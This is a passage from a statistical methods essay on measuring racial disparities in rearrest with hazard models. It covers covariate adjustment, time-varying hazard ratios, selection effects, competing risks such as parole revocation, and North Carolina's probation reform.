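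They then fitted a separate Cox model for each combination of race and gender. These models estimate how age or prior arrests relate to the hazard within each group, but they don't give a hazard ratio between the groups. Each additional year of age lowered the hazard of any new charge by 4.8% among Black men and 2.3% among white men, which compounds to 39% and 21% over ten years. If Black and white men with otherwise similar records had the same hazard at age 31, the Black-to-white hazard ratio would be about 1.33 at age 20 and 0.79 at age 40. An overall ratio near 1 could therefore hide a gap among young men.

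Sheeran (2025) found a similar pattern among people released from the Milwaukee County jail. Black men accounted for the racial difference in new charges within 12 months, and young Black men had the highest odds of a new charge. The analysis looked at whether people were charged within the year, so it does not show how soon the charges came.

Butcher and colleagues provide the most recent adjusted ratios, from random samples of 2,660 people booked in New Orleans and 2,798 in Lucas County, Ohio. Their models adjust for sex, bookings in the previous two years, neighborhood deprivation, time in jail and the year of the booking. These are the ratios for nonwhite compared with white people, with approximate 95% confidence intervals where the published figures allow them:

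| | Within one year | Within two years |
|---|---|---|
| New Orleans | 1.48 (1.17–1.87) | 1.60 (1.29–1.99) |
| Lucas County | 1.06 (not significant) | 1.19 (1.03–1.36) |

Both ratios are higher in the two-year column, but this is weak evidence that the gaps grew with time. The one-year models include people booked in three years, while the two-year models leave out those booked in the most recent year, who had not yet been followed for two years. The two columns therefore cover different sets of people. Fitting both models only to people booked in the two earlier years would remove that problem.

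### What to adjust for

A model built only to predict rearrest can include any characteristic that improves its predictions. RAND's *Safe to Hire*, for example, describes a Cox model that uses data from seven states to predict a job candidate's recidivism from their criminal record. But a characteristic that predicts well may still be the wrong one to hold constant when comparing racial groups.

Most comparisons should adjust for age. In the Michigan data, Black men were on average 3.25 years younger than white men. That difference alone would produce a Black-to-white ratio of 1.08 using the age effect estimated for white men, or 1.17 using the steeper effect for Black men.

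Butcher and colleagues leave age out of their Cox models, so the ratio of 1.19 in Lucas County could reflect age differences if the groups there differed in age by as much as in Michigan. In their separate logistic models, which include age, each additional year of age lowered the odds of a new felony booking in Lucas County by about 2% and had almost no effect on misdemeanor bookings. This suggests that a three-year age difference would account for a ratio of at most about 1.07. A difference of that size could not explain the ratio of 1.48 in New Orleans, where age had an even weaker effect.

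How age enters the model also matters. Using a single coefficient for age means assuming that the hazard falls by the same percentage between 20 and 21 as between 50 and 51. If it actually falls fastest among the young, and one group has more 20-year-olds, the estimated effect of race will include part of the effect of age. Using age bands or a curve instead avoids this.

A long record of prior arrests may show that someone offends often, and leaving it out of the model can make a difference in past offending look like a difference in treatment. Grodensky, Silver and Demichele (2025), in *How much does criminal history contribute to racial differences in arraignment outcomes?*, say that racial differences in court may arise partly because Black people are more likely to have a criminal history. But a record also depends on past policing. Stone and Rydberg cite earlier work suggesting that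 unequal chances of detection and arrest become "baked in" to people's records.

Adjusting for prior arrests can then hide the same unequal policing after release. In the earlier example, two groups both average 1.5 offenses a year, but the chance of arrest for each offense is 20% in one and 30% in the other. This difference in policing alone makes the hazard ratio 1.5 at the start of follow-up. If offending rates vary between people and follow the same exponential distribution in both groups, people with two arrests in the past five years average 1.8 offenses a year in the lightly policed group and 1.4 in the heavily policed one, because it takes fewer offenses to get two arrests under heavier policing. Their hazards are 0.36 and 0.42 a year, so the hazard ratio between people with the same arrest record is 1.15.

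Reporting only the adjusted ratio of 1.15 would miss most of the disparity if policing had produced it, but reporting only the 1.5 would be misleading if one group really had offended more. Reporting the ratio with and without adjustment for prior arrests shows how much depends on this choice, though readers can't tell from either ratio how much of the arrest record reflects policing.

In Michigan, white men with a previous drug charge had a 37% higher hazard of any new charge than white men without one, but there was no such difference among Black men. Stone and Rydberg warn that risk assessments that count previous drug charges may overpredict reoffending by Black people. A Cox model would have the same fault if it used one drug-charge coefficient for everyone, without an interaction with race.

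**Jobs and housing** may be pathways through which race affects rearrest. Suppose the hazard is 0.20 a year for people with a job and 0.40 for those without one, whatever their race. If 60% of white people and 40% of Black people have jobs, their average hazards at the start are 0.28 and 0.32, a ratio of 1.14. After adjustment for employment, the ratio is exactly 1. If employers' discrimination caused the difference in jobs, race still affected rearrest in this example, but it did so through employment. Estimating how much of a real gap arises through each pathway requires further assumptions about cause.

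How much a pathway matters may also depend on a person's risk. Jacobs and Skeem, whose work Han and colleagues cite, found that neighborhood disadvantage increased recidivism among people at relatively low individual risk but not among those at higher risk. Adjusting for neighborhood might therefore reduce the racial gap in the low-risk group but not in higher-risk groups. Butcher and colleagues found no clear association between neighborhood deprivation and time to a new booking, but they measured deprivation only by zip code and estimated a single association for everyone.

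Jobs and housing also change after release. If a study records whether each person found work in the first six months, people rearrested in the second week will usually count as unemployed because they had almost no time to look for work. Employment will then seem to prevent rearrest even if it has no effect. A Cox model can avoid this by updating each person's employment status on the day it changes, so that at each rearrest it compares people by whether they had a job at that time.

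The right covariates therefore depend on the question:

| Question | Hold constant |
|---|---|
| How much sooner do police rearrest one group than the other? | Nothing |
| Is there a gap between people of the same age and sex? | Age and sex |
| Do people with the same COMPAS rating have the same hazard? | The rating |
| Does a gap remain among people whose files look alike? | Age, sex, charges and criminal history |
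| Does a gap remain among people who also have similar jobs and housing? | All of these, with jobs and housing updated over time |

### Comparing adjusted and unadjusted ratios

The fall in the ratio after adjustment does not reliably measure how much of the gap the covariates explain if the models also differ in other ways. In the low-risk Broward group, ProPublica's ratio was 1.32 and Han and colleagues' adjusted ratio was 1.25, which makes the gap a fifth smaller on the logarithmic scale that Cox models use. But the models used different samples and different starting dates, and these differences alone could produce a change of that size.

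Adjusting for a covariate can also change the hazard ratio when the covariate explains none of the gap. Suppose half of each group has a characteristic that goes with a hazard ten times as high. White people with the characteristic have a stable hazard of 1.0 a year, those without it have a stable hazard of 0.1, and the matching Black hazards are 1.5 times as high. Adjusting for the characteristic gives a hazard ratio of 1.5. Without the adjustment, the ratio of cumulative hazards after two years is only 1.25. Police rearrest the high-hazard Black people soonest, so the Black people still in the risk set are increasingly those with low hazards.

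Predicted percentages don't have this problem. A researcher can use a fitted Cox model to predict what share of each group police would rearrest within two years, then repeat the prediction after giving the Black group the white group's mix of ages and records. In the example, the predictions are 52% for white people and 60% for Black people both before and after this change, which correctly shows that the characteristic accounts for none of the gap.

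## Hazard ratios that change over time

A Cox model with a single coefficient for race assumes that the hazard ratio stays the same throughout follow-up. Among people released from state prisons in 2008, the hazard ratio between Black and white people stayed close to 1.2 for ten years, but the ratio between Hispanic and white people changed. Within a year of release, police had arrested 44.2% of the Hispanic group and 39.6% of the white group. The two groups' cumulative arrest curves crossed between years 6 and 7, and by year 10 police had arrested 78.9% of the Hispanic group and 80.2% of the white group.

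If the crossing came at six and a half years and the white hazard was steady from year 6 onward, the average hazards were roughly these:

| Average hazard per year | Year 1 | From year 1 to the crossing | From the crossing to year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.504 | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Hispanic | 0.583 | 0.146 | 0.049 |
| Hazard ratio | 1.16 | 0.91 | 0.73 |

The first column needs neither assumption. Moving the crossing to year 6 or year 7 changes the last ratio to 0.76 or 0.69.

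The hazards changed order well before the curves crossed. Among people who were not arrested in the first year, the Hispanic hazard was already lower on average, but it took about five more years to offset the extra arrests of the first year. Dating the change from the point where the curves cross would probably put it several years too late.

A single Cox hazard ratio for the whole decade would be about 1.02, which suggests almost no difference, but the ratio for the first year alone would be 1.16. Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026), in *How to interpret hazard ratios*, warn that when the true ratio varies, the Cox estimate is a weighted average that also depends on when people are censored. Two counties with identical patterns of rearrest could therefore get different ratios just because one kept records for longer.

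The pattern is not peculiar to the 2008 releases, since the early Hispanic–white gap in the 2005 cohort also nearly closed.

### Checking for a constant ratio

A log-log plot shows ln(−ln S(t)), the logarithm of the cumulative hazard, for each group. If the hazard ratio between two groups is constant, their cumulative hazards differ by the same factor at all times, so their curves stay a fixed vertical distance apart. The distance between the curves for Black and white prisoners is 0.18 at both one year and ten years, but for Hispanic and white prisoners it falls from 0.15 to −0.04 over the same period.

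Schoenfeld residuals check the same assumption one arrest at a time. Suppose a Cox model codes Hispanic people as 1 and white people as 0. At each arrest, the model gives a probability that the arrested person is Hispanic, based on who is in the risk set. The residual is the actual code minus that probability. If the probability is 0.4, the arrest of a Hispanic person gives a residual of 0.6 and the arrest of a white person gives −0.4. If the hazard ratio is constant, the residuals average about zero at every stage of follow-up. In the federal data, they would average above zero in the first year and below zero later.

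Software can test whether the residuals have a trend, but the p-value depends heavily on the number of arrests. In a national file, even a trivial change will be statistically significant, while in a small county's data the test may miss a reversal. Mats Stensrud and the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán have argued that researchers should abandon testing for proportional hazards because it is pointless. Their advice is sound if researchers instead assume that the ratio changes and estimate it accordingly, but not if they take it as permission to report one ratio without looking at the curves.

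### Estimating a ratio that changes

The simplest remedy is to estimate a separate hazard ratio for each period, as in the table above. A smoother version lets the coefficient for race change over time along a curve, usually a spline, which is made of short polynomial pieces joined together. Bifenzi and Jacqmin-Gadda (2026), in *Built-in Selection Bias in Proportional Hazards Models with Omitted Covariates*, tested this on 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 people each. The spline tracked the true changing ratio closely except near the start, where only eight events had occurred on average. A county studying the first weeks after release would have the same problem.

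A weighted log-rank test gives more importance to some arrests than others. The ordinary test adds up observed minus expected arrests, and the weighted version first multiplies each difference by a number such as S(t), which favors early arrests, or 1 − S(t), which favors late ones. For samples of 10,000 Hispanic and 10,000 white people with the federal arrest rates, the approximate z-scores would be:

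| Weights | z (positive means more Hispanic arrests than expected) |
|---|---|
| Early arrests count more | 4.1 |
| All arrests count equally | 1.4 |
| Late arrests count more | −2.7 |

A researcher who chose the weights after seeing the curves could report a significant gap in either direction.

The restricted mean is the average time free of arrest up to a cut-off, and calculating it requires no assumption about the hazard ratio. If the federal gap closed in a straight line between year 1 and the crossing, Hispanic people averaged about a month and a half less time free of arrest over the ten years, even though fewer of them had been arrested by the end. A study should report both the restricted mean and the share of each group arrested by the end.

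### Selection among people still free

A hazard ratio can change over time even if no individual's risk does. After two years, most of the people with the highest hazards have left the risk set, so those who remain are a selected group.

In the last section's example, half of each group has a high hazard and half has a low one. The hazards are 1.0 and 0.1 a year in the first group, and 1.5 and 0.15 in the second. These hazards never change, so the ratio between the groups stays at 1.5 at both levels.

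Start with 1,000 people in each group. After one year, the first group still has 500 × exp(−1.0) = 184 high-hazard people and 500 × exp(−0.1) = 452 low-hazard people. The average hazard among these 636 people is

(184 × 1.0 + 452 × 0.1) / 636 = 0.360

The second group has 112 high-hazard and 430 low-hazard people left, and their average is

(112 × 1.5 + 430 × 0.15) / 542 = 0.428

The observed hazard ratio is now 0.428/0.360 = 1.19. The same calculation for later dates gives:

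| Years since release | High-hazard share of those left, first group | High-hazard share of those left, second group | Hazard, first group | Hazard, second group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.550 | 0.825 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 29% | 21% | 0.360 | 0.428 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 14% | 6% | 0.228 | 0.235 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 6% | 2% | 0.157 | 0.173 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.110 | 0.152 | 1.38 |

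After two years the gap seems to have vanished. Police have rearrested high-hazard people faster in the second group, so they make up a smaller share of the people not yet rearrested there. This nearly cancels the higher hazard of each individual in that group. Later, almost no high-hazard people are left in either group, and the hazard ratio climbs back toward 1.5. Bartlett and colleagues find the same dip and recovery in a hypothetical drug trial where an undiscovered gene raises some patients' risk of death.

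Vaupel and Yashin (1985) open *Heterogeneity's Ruses* with recidivism as an example of this effect. They imagine that released prisoners are either "reformed" or "incorrigible", with constant hazards of 0.01 and 0.06. If four in five are incorrigible, the overall hazard starts at 0.05 and falls toward 0.01, although nobody becomes less likely to return to crime. A parole board that saw the falling curve might conclude that time in the community reforms people, but the curve falls only because the incorrigible reoffend sooner and leave the risk set.

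Comparing times instead of hazards avoids the distortion in the two-group example. Half of the first group has been rearrested after 1.8 years and half of the second after 1.2 years, and the second group also takes two-thirds as long to reach every other percentage. Accelerated failure time models estimate this ratio of times, and Bifenzi and Jacqmin-Gadda recommend considering them because omitted risk factors do not bias the estimate in the same way. The ratio is the same at every percentage in this example only because each person's hazard is constant. No single ratio of times could describe the Hispanic and white curves, since they cross.

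### Gaps that seem to grow or reverse

Selection can also make a gap seem to open late. Suppose the hazard is 1.5 times as high in the second group only for low-hazard people, while high-hazard people have a hazard of 1.0 in both groups. At release the high-hazard people account for most arrests, so the overall ratio is close to 1. As they leave, the difference among everyone else becomes visible. The reverse happens if only the high-hazard people differ:

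| Years since release | Ratio of 1.5 for everyone | Ratio of 1.5 for low-hazard people only | Ratio of 1.5 for high-hazard people only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.05 | 1.45 |
| 1 | 1.19 | 1.12 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 1.03 | 1.24 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 1.35 | 0.77 |

In each column, the underlying disparity is constant from the day of release. A researcher who saw only the observed ratios would describe the middle pattern as a gap that emerges over time and might look for a cause in the second or third year, such as lost housing or the end of a reentry program.

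The last column shows what Vaupel and Yashin call a crossover, in which the disadvantaged group appears to have the lower risk later on. They discussed Black and white death rates in the United States, which cross at advanced ages, and suggested that selection might explain part of the crossover.

So far both groups have had the same mix of people at release, as they would in a randomized trial, but racial groups leaving jail may differ in their mix. If the hazards are 1.0 and 0.1 in both groups, but 60% of one group and 40% of the other have the high hazard, the ratio is 1.39 at release, about 1.5 after one year and 1.08 after five. Race makes no difference here among people with the same level of risk. With only two types and identical hazards, the ratio can't cross below 1, though Vaupel and Yashin write that a difference in mix could produce a crossover on its own. It stays above 1 because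 the group that starts with more high-hazard people always has a larger share of them among those not yet rearrested.

The survival curves are more informative than the hazards here. If two groups start with the same mix of risks and people in one group have a higher hazard at each level of risk, a smaller share of that group will be free of arrest at every later date. Selection can therefore make the hazards cross, but not the survival curves. The Hispanic and white survival curves did cross, so selection from identical starting mixes cannot be the whole explanation. Either the groups differed in their mix of risks at release, or individual hazards changed differently, or more of the later Hispanic arrests are missing from the records.

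### People who are never rearrested

One way for the mix to differ is in the share of people who will never have another arrest. Split models, which Schmidt and Witte developed for recidivism, estimate this share directly. If p is the share who will eventually be rearrested and S₁(t) is the survival function for those people alone, the curve for the whole group is

S(t) = (1 − p) + p × S₁(t)

It levels off at 1 − p instead of falling to zero.

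These models produce two simple patterns in the hazard ratio between racial groups. Suppose 60% of one group and 50% of another will eventually be rearrested, with the same timing among those people. The hazard ratio is 0.60/0.50 = 1.2 at release. It then rises toward the odds ratio, (0.60/0.40)/(0.50/0.50) = 1.5, because people who will never be rearrested come to make up most of those not yet rearrested sooner in the second group. If instead 60% of both groups will be rearrested, with constant hazards of 1.5 and 1.0 per year among those people, the ratio starts at 1.5 and falls to 1.06 after one year and 0.62 after two. It falls because the faster group has fewer people left who will be rearrested.

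Schmidt and Witte's North Carolina data resembled the first case because race affected whether people returned to prison but not how soon. A Cox model of the same data would tend to show the racial gap widening over time, even though nothing about the people changed after release.

A split model can also reproduce the Hispanic–white crossing. Suppose 80.3% of white people and 78.9% of Hispanic people would ever be arrested, with constant hazards of 0.68 and 0.82 a year among those people. The model then matches the published percentages for years 1 and 10 in both groups, and the curves cross after about five years. This match is no evidence for the model, because it has two adjustable numbers for each group and fits two percentages for each. It fits the years in between badly, predicting that police would have arrested 60% of white people by year 2 and 78% by year 5, when the actual figures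 were 54.8% and 72.3%. Even among people who will be rearrested, the hazard must fall over time, or some of them must have much lower hazards than others.

It is still plausible that a larger share of Hispanic people are never rearrested. Some noncitizens are deported after prison, for example, and an arrest abroad would not appear in American records.

Estimating the share requires very long follow-up. Bierens and Carvalho report that the split model had some difficulty fitting the data even with the 70 to 81 months of follow-up in Schmidt and Witte's data. They consider the model feasible only with much longer periods, such as the 21 years in a study by Escarela and colleagues. They still see a good reason to want such a model, because assuming that everyone released will eventually commit another crime rules out any lasting effect of prison programs.

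### How much selection matters in practice

Hernán's 2010 commentary, *The hazards of hazard ratios*, made the problem widely known in medicine. Its example was a trial of hormone therapy in which the hazard ratio for heart disease fell from 1.81 in the first year to about 0.70 after six years. Hernán argued that the ratio could fall this way because the women most susceptible to the treatment's harm had their heart attacks early. If so, the later ratio would wrongly suggest that the therapy protects against heart disease.

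Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies*, tested whether selection could have produced those numbers. They simulated trials of the same size in which the true hazard ratio stayed at 1.81 and a hidden factor multiplied some women's hazard by 25. The last-period ratio did not fall to 0.70 in any of the 6,000 simulated trials. They think other causes are more likely, including the 42% of women who stopped taking the hormones, though that does not explain the whole decline.

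This result is less reassuring for research on rearrest. Only 335 of about 16,600 women in the trial had a heart attack or died of heart disease, so very few susceptible women left the risk set. Selection is much stronger when most people have the event. In the simulation by Abrahamowicz and colleagues that comes closest to the 2008 state-prison cohort, 80% of people had the event within ten years, and half had ten times the hazard of the rest. The true hazard ratio was 2.0 throughout, but the estimated ratio was about 1.3 in year 2, 1.2 in year 4 and 1.8 in year 10. A single Cox ratio for the whole period was about 1.5.

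Selection is a smaller problem for the low-risk defendants in Broward County, because police rearrested only about 20% of them during follow-up. In a simulation with that share of events, where a quarter of the people had ten times the hazard of the rest, the Cox model underestimated the log hazard ratio by 18%. An error of that size would reduce a true hazard ratio of 1.35 to 1.28. Selection is therefore unlikely to have changed Han and colleagues' result much, especially in the first nine months, when even fewer people had left the risk set.

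Abrahamowicz and colleagues also claim that hidden susceptibility cannot explain a treatment effect that grows over time, because in their simulations it pulls the hazard ratio toward 1. That holds only if the treatment has the same effect on everyone. *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* (Dumas and Stensrud, 2025) gives a counterexample. In an imaginary cancer trial, a drug halves the hazard of death for half of the patients, from 0.05 to 0.025 a year. The other half have a hazard of 0.1 with or without the drug. The overall ratio is 0.0625/0.075 = 0.83 in the first year and then moves further from 1, because the patients whom the drug cannot help die sooner. A racial gap confined to people at low risk of rearrest would grow for the same reason.

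The disagreement is partly about what a hazard ratio means. Dumas and Stensrud prefer to compare survival probabilities at fixed dates, which do not depend on who remains in the risk set. Bartlett and colleagues reply that the ratio is still a valid causal measure for a whole population in a randomized trial, provided nobody reads it as the change in each person's hazard. They too think survival probabilities may be easier to communicate.

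Race is not randomly assigned, so much of this causal argument does not apply to recidivism. The Hispanic-to-white hazard ratio of 0.73 late in the decade correctly describes people who had gone that long without an arrest, and a parole board can use it to decide whom to keep supervising. But it does not show that the average Hispanic person's hazard fell faster than the average white person's.

### Separating selection from real change

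One curve per group is not enough to tell the two apart. A common model of hidden risk, called gamma frailty, gives each person a fixed multiplier on the hazard, with an average of 1 and a variance of θ. If the average person's hazard at release is λ a year and never changes, the group's survival function is

S(t) = (1 + θλt)^(−1/θ)

With λ = 0.78 and θ = 1.6, this model matches the white federal figures for years 1 and 10. It predicts that 54% are arrested by year 2 and 71% by year 5, compared with the actual 54.8% and 72.3%. So a model in which each person's risk stays constant comes within about 1.5 points of a curve whose hazard falls by more than 85%. A model in which everyone has the same hazard, and it falls steeply after release, could fit just as well.

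The choice between these models affects the Black–white comparison, even though the observed ratio there is steady. If hidden risks vary this much in both groups and each Black person has r times the hazard of a comparable white person, Bifenzi and Jacqmin-Gadda show that the observed ratio is

HR(t) = r × (1 + θλt) / (1 + rθλt)

which starts at r and shrinks toward 1. Matching the first-year arrests requires r = 1.31. Police would then have arrested 83% of Black people by year 10, but the actual figure was 85.6%. To reach it, r would have to average about 1.7 over the decade. On this model, the constant observed ratio of 1.2 conceals a disparity between comparable individuals that grew. If people differ less than the model assumes, and individual hazards really do fall with time, the disparity may have been constant after all.

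Period-specific ratios, splines and Schoenfeld residuals can't distinguish real change in the hazard ratio from selection, because they all describe the observed ratio. Abrahamowicz and colleagues found that flexible models could make this distinction in large datasets. But in the simulations behind that conclusion, only about 10% of people had the event in one case and 28% in the other. If 80% of people were rearrested, selection alone would produce a change large enough to detect with these models.

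Repeated spells offer better evidence, because each release of the same person gives another time to rearrest. People with a high fixed hazard should be rearrested quickly every time, so the similarity between a person's spells gives a separate estimate of how much fixed hazards differ between people. If fixed differences with θ = 1.6 explained the whole white curve, then in 72% of random pairs of people, the person rearrested sooner after a first release would also be rearrested sooner after a second. A figure close to 50% would mean that fixed differences explain little, and that individual hazards must really decline.

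Even this evidence is limited to people who are rearrested and released again, because only they have a second spell. They are also older at their second release and have a longer record, which may attract more police attention. Some of the similarity between a person's spells could come from living in a heavily policed neighborhood throughout, rather than from lasting characteristics of the person.

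If the hazard ratio between racial groups falls over time in the full sample but stays constant among people of the same age and criminal history, selection on those characteristics probably caused the fall. If it also falls among people of the same age and criminal history, the cause may be a real change or other differences that the files do not record.

Sudden changes in the hazard ratio are the easiest to interpret, because selection works gradually. Suppose some people finish parole after 12 months and others after 24, and for both sets of people the hazard ratio between racial groups drops in the month supervision ends. Selection would not be expected to speed up at both of those times. A change in supervision, or in how officers record violations, would explain the drops much better.

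## Returns to custody, deaths and other events that prevent a rearrest

Some people leave the risk set without a rearrest. A judge or parole board may revoke their probation or parole for a technical violation and send them to jail or prison, or they may die. Analysts who plot Kaplan-Meier curves usually treat these people as censored, which assumes that police would otherwise have rearrested them at the same rate as the people who stayed free. If revocation is more common in one racial group, an error in this assumption affects that group's curve more.

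### Why a return to custody is not ordinary censoring

The assumption is doubtful for someone like Eli in the earlier example, whose missed probation appointments may have been a sign that a new arrest was near. But someone sent back because they can't pay the monthly supervision fee may be no more likely to commit a crime than anyone else. Censoring could therefore underestimate the risk of those sent back in one place and estimate it about correctly in another, depending on which rules officials enforce.

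How closely officers watch people on parole also matters. *Supervision Intensity and Parole Outcomes* (2014) examined five kinds of parole violation among 79,082 people released from prison in California. More intensive supervision was most strongly linked to violations for absconding, or running away from supervision. In New York, the Columbia Justice Lab found that Black and Latinx people were under supervision, and were imprisoned for parole violations, at higher rates than white people.

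Records of first events can't directly show whether the independence assumption holds, because nobody observes when a person in custody would otherwise have been rearrested. Testing it requires further assumptions. Bierens and Carvalho tested it for misdemeanor and felony rearrests among people released from prison in 1983, assuming a particular shape for each hazard and allowing a hidden characteristic to affect both. In all nine states they could model, they rejected the hypothesis that the times to the two kinds of rearrest were independent among people with the same recorded characteristics.

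The racial gap in their results also depended on the kind of arrest. Black people had a higher hazard of a felony arrest in all nine states, but in five of them race had no significant effect on misdemeanor arrests. In California, the hazard ratio was 1.83 for felonies and 0.93 for misdemeanors. A study that measures time to the first arrest of any kind would combine these two results.

### Cause-specific hazards, cumulative incidence and the Fine-Gray model

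Let T now be the time to whichever comes first, a rearrest or a revocation. The cause-specific hazard of rearrest is the rate of rearrest among people who have had neither event:

h₁(t) = lim P(t ≤ T < t + Δt and the event is a rearrest | T ≥ t) / Δt, as Δt → 0

The hazard of revocation, h₂(t), has the same form. A Cox regression that censors revocations estimates ratios of h₁. Using such a ratio to describe people who are still free requires no assumption about what the others would have done had they stayed free. Converting the hazard into a share rearrested with 1 − exp(−H₁(t)), as a Kaplan-Meier curve also does, requires such an assumption.

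The cumulative incidence is the probability of a rearrest by time t before any revocation. It multiplies the hazard at each moment by S(u), the share of people who have had neither event by then:

F₁(t) = ∫ S(u) h₁(u) du, from 0 to t

The standard estimate is named after Odd Aalen and Søren Johansen. At each rearrest time, it multiplies the share still free just beforehand by the fraction of the risk set rearrested, then adds up the results. In the earlier example of ten people, suppose the two who disappeared in months 4 and 7 had gone back to custody. The shares still free before the arrests in months 2, 5 and 9 are then 1, 0.8 and 0.5, and the estimate is

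1 × 1/10 + 0.8 × 2/8 + 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.40

Four of the ten people were rearrested, or 40%. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of 46% also includes the rearrests expected of the two missing people.

Suppose now that people in two large groups have the same rearrest hazard, 0.30 a year, but different revocation hazards, 0.10 in the first group and 0.30 in the second. With constant hazards, the cumulative incidence is

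F₁(t) = h₁ / (h₁ + h₂) × (1 − exp(−(h₁ + h₂)t))

| After two years | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested first | 41% | 35% |
| Revoked first | 14% | 35% |
| Neither | 45% | 30% |
| Kaplan-Meier estimate of rearrest, censoring revocations | 45% | 45% |

Police rearrest people who are still free at the same rate in both groups. The six-point gap in the first row arises only because revocation returns more of the second group to custody before police can rearrest them.

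Two groups can also have the same cumulative incidence of rearrest when their rearrest hazards differ. If the second group's rearrest hazard were 0.377, about 26% higher than the first group's, 41% of each group would be rearrested before the competing event. A study should therefore report the cumulative incidence of both rearrest and the competing event, along with the cause-specific hazards.

The Fine-Gray model, published in 1999, is a regression for the cumulative incidence. It resembles Cox regression but uses a different hazard, called the subdistribution hazard:

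−d ln(1 − F₁(t)) / dt

The Fine-Gray model keeps people in the risk set after a revocation, even though they are in custody. It assumes that the ratio of the groups' subdistribution hazards is constant over time. In the example, the ratio of the second group's hazard to the first's instead falls from 1 at the start to 0.60 after two years. A single Fine-Gray estimate would be about 0.8, and anyone who mistook it for an ordinary hazard ratio would conclude that police rearrest free people more slowly in the second group than in the first.

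Each measure answers a different question:

| Question | Measure | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| How fast do police rearrest people who are still free? | Cause-specific hazard | Same in both groups |
| What share do police rearrest before any revocation? | Cumulative incidence | 41% and 35% |
| How is a characteristic related to that share? | Fine-Gray model | Ratio of about 0.8 |
| What share would police rearrest if revocations stopped? | Kaplan-Meier, if revocation is independent of rearrest | 45% in both groups |

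Ostermann and Hyatt, in *The influence of technical violation revocations on parole efficacy*, describe two other practices, ignoring revocations and combining them with rearrests. They found that the choice can change the size and nature of a study's results. Combining the two events in the example gives 55% for the first group and 70% for the second. The second group can therefore look safer than the first, equally risky or much riskier, depending on how the researcher handles revocations.

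Official statistics also sometimes combine returns to custody with new arrests. The federal Bureau of Prisons counts a return to prison for a technical violation as recidivism. The Council on Criminal Justice (2023) excluded these returns from its analysis of people released under the First Step Act, a federal sentencing law, to separate them from arrests for new crimes.

Deaths usually matter much less than revocations over a few years. Fernandez and colleagues' five-year death rates, 4.7% for white people and 3.0% for Black people, correspond to hazards of about 0.010 and 0.006 a year. If both groups had a rearrest hazard of 0.30 a year, 44.7% of white people and 44.9% of Black people would be rearrested within two years. Deaths would matter more in a long study of older people. Cumulative incidence is also the more natural measure here, because we can't observe how many people police would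 rearrest if nobody died, and no policy could bring that about.

### Technical violations in North Carolina

Rose (2021), in *Who Gets a Second Chance?*, used a change in the law to find out what people would have done if judges had not sent them to jail or prison for technical violations. The data cover all 531,099 people who began supervised probation in North Carolina from 2006 to 2018, and their 708,623 periods of probation. Courts usually order probation instead of prison, so Rose measured time from the start of probation.

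The rules included paying fees, reporting to an officer and passing drug tests. Officers recorded at least one violation in 62% of probation periods that began from 2006 to 2010, and unpaid fees in 50%. Black probationers were 17 percentage points more likely than others to have an administrative violation, such as unpaid fees. Adjusting for age, criminal history, district, school test scores and other characteristics reduced the difference to about 10 points.

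Before the reform, judges could revoke probation for any of these violations. For violations on or after December 1, 2011, they could revoke it only if the person had committed a new crime or absconded, with a narrow exception for people already confined twice for violations. The main alternative was a shorter confinement of up to 90 days.

Rose compared people who began probation before and after the reform, and recorded whether a rearrest or a technical revocation came first within a year. People on unsupervised probation, whom the reform barely affected, served as a control group for general trends in crime. The main comparison used 546,006 periods of probation, including the controls:

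| Within one year | Black | Non-Black |
|---|---|---|
| Technical revocation before the reform | 17.6% | 12.7% |
| Change in revocations due to the reform | −7.4 points | −3.6 points |
| Rearrest before the reform | 31.5% | 26.5% |
| Change in rearrests due to the reform | +2.3 points | +2.0 points |
| Share rearrested among those spared revocation | 31% | 56% |

The last row shows the increase in rearrests divided by the fall in revocations. For every 100 Black probationers whom the reform kept out of prison, police rearrested about 31 within the year, compared with 56 for every 100 other probationers and 37 for every 100 overall. The estimates are imprecise, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 5 to 44 points for the 25-point difference between Black and other probationers.

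The division is valid only if the reform raised arrests solely by leaving more people free. If weaker punishments had also made people more willing to commit crimes, the hazard of arrest should have risen even among people who had not yet broken a rule. Rose tested this with a Cox model that censored people at their first rule violation and found no increase in that hazard.

The shorter confinements also complicate the comparison, because some people spared revocation were not free for the whole year. But in 2015 North Carolina abolished these confinements for people convicted of misdemeanors, and the racial pattern in that group was the same in 2016.

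These results also test the assumption behind censoring. If the people spared revocation had been rearrested at their group's average rate, rearrests would have risen by 2.3 points among Black probationers and 0.9 points among others. They actually rose by 2.3 and 2.0 points. Before the reform, a Kaplan-Meier curve that censored revocations would therefore have been roughly right for Black probationers but would have underestimated rearrest among other probationers, exaggerating the racial gap. The people spared had only part of the year left to be rearrested, so in both groups their risk was somewhat higher than this comparison suggests.

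Violations predicted future arrest much less accurately for Black probationers than for others. Among people who would not have been rearrested within the year, 9.1% of Black probationers and 2.5% of others had their probation revoked under the rules affected by the reform. These rules also missed about 93% of the people in each group who would be rearrested. Differences in the risk of rearrest explained less than 10% of the racial gap in revocations under these rules.

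The reform reduced the racial gap in technical revocations from about five percentage points to less than one. It increased rearrests by about two points in both groups, so the gap in rearrests grew by only 0.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.7 to 1.3.

### Rose's competing-risks model

The one-year comparison cannot show which rules predicted rearrest, since the reform changed several at once. It also ignores when events happened within the year. Rose therefore modeled the weekly chance p of each event among people who had not yet had it, for up to three years:

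ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ(t) + βX + U

Rearrest and revocation have separate equations. In each, the first term lets the chance of that event change with time on probation, X contains characteristics such as age, and U is a person's hidden tendency toward that event, which stays the same each time they are on probation. A person's two hidden tendencies can be related, so revocation need not be independent of rearrest. Rose fitted the model separately by race and sex.

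Data on people with more than one period of probation make it possible to estimate their hidden tendencies to be revoked and to be rearrested. If people whose probation is revoked quickly the first time tend to be rearrested quickly the next time, the two tendencies must be related. Estimating this relationship from first events alone would require stronger assumptions.

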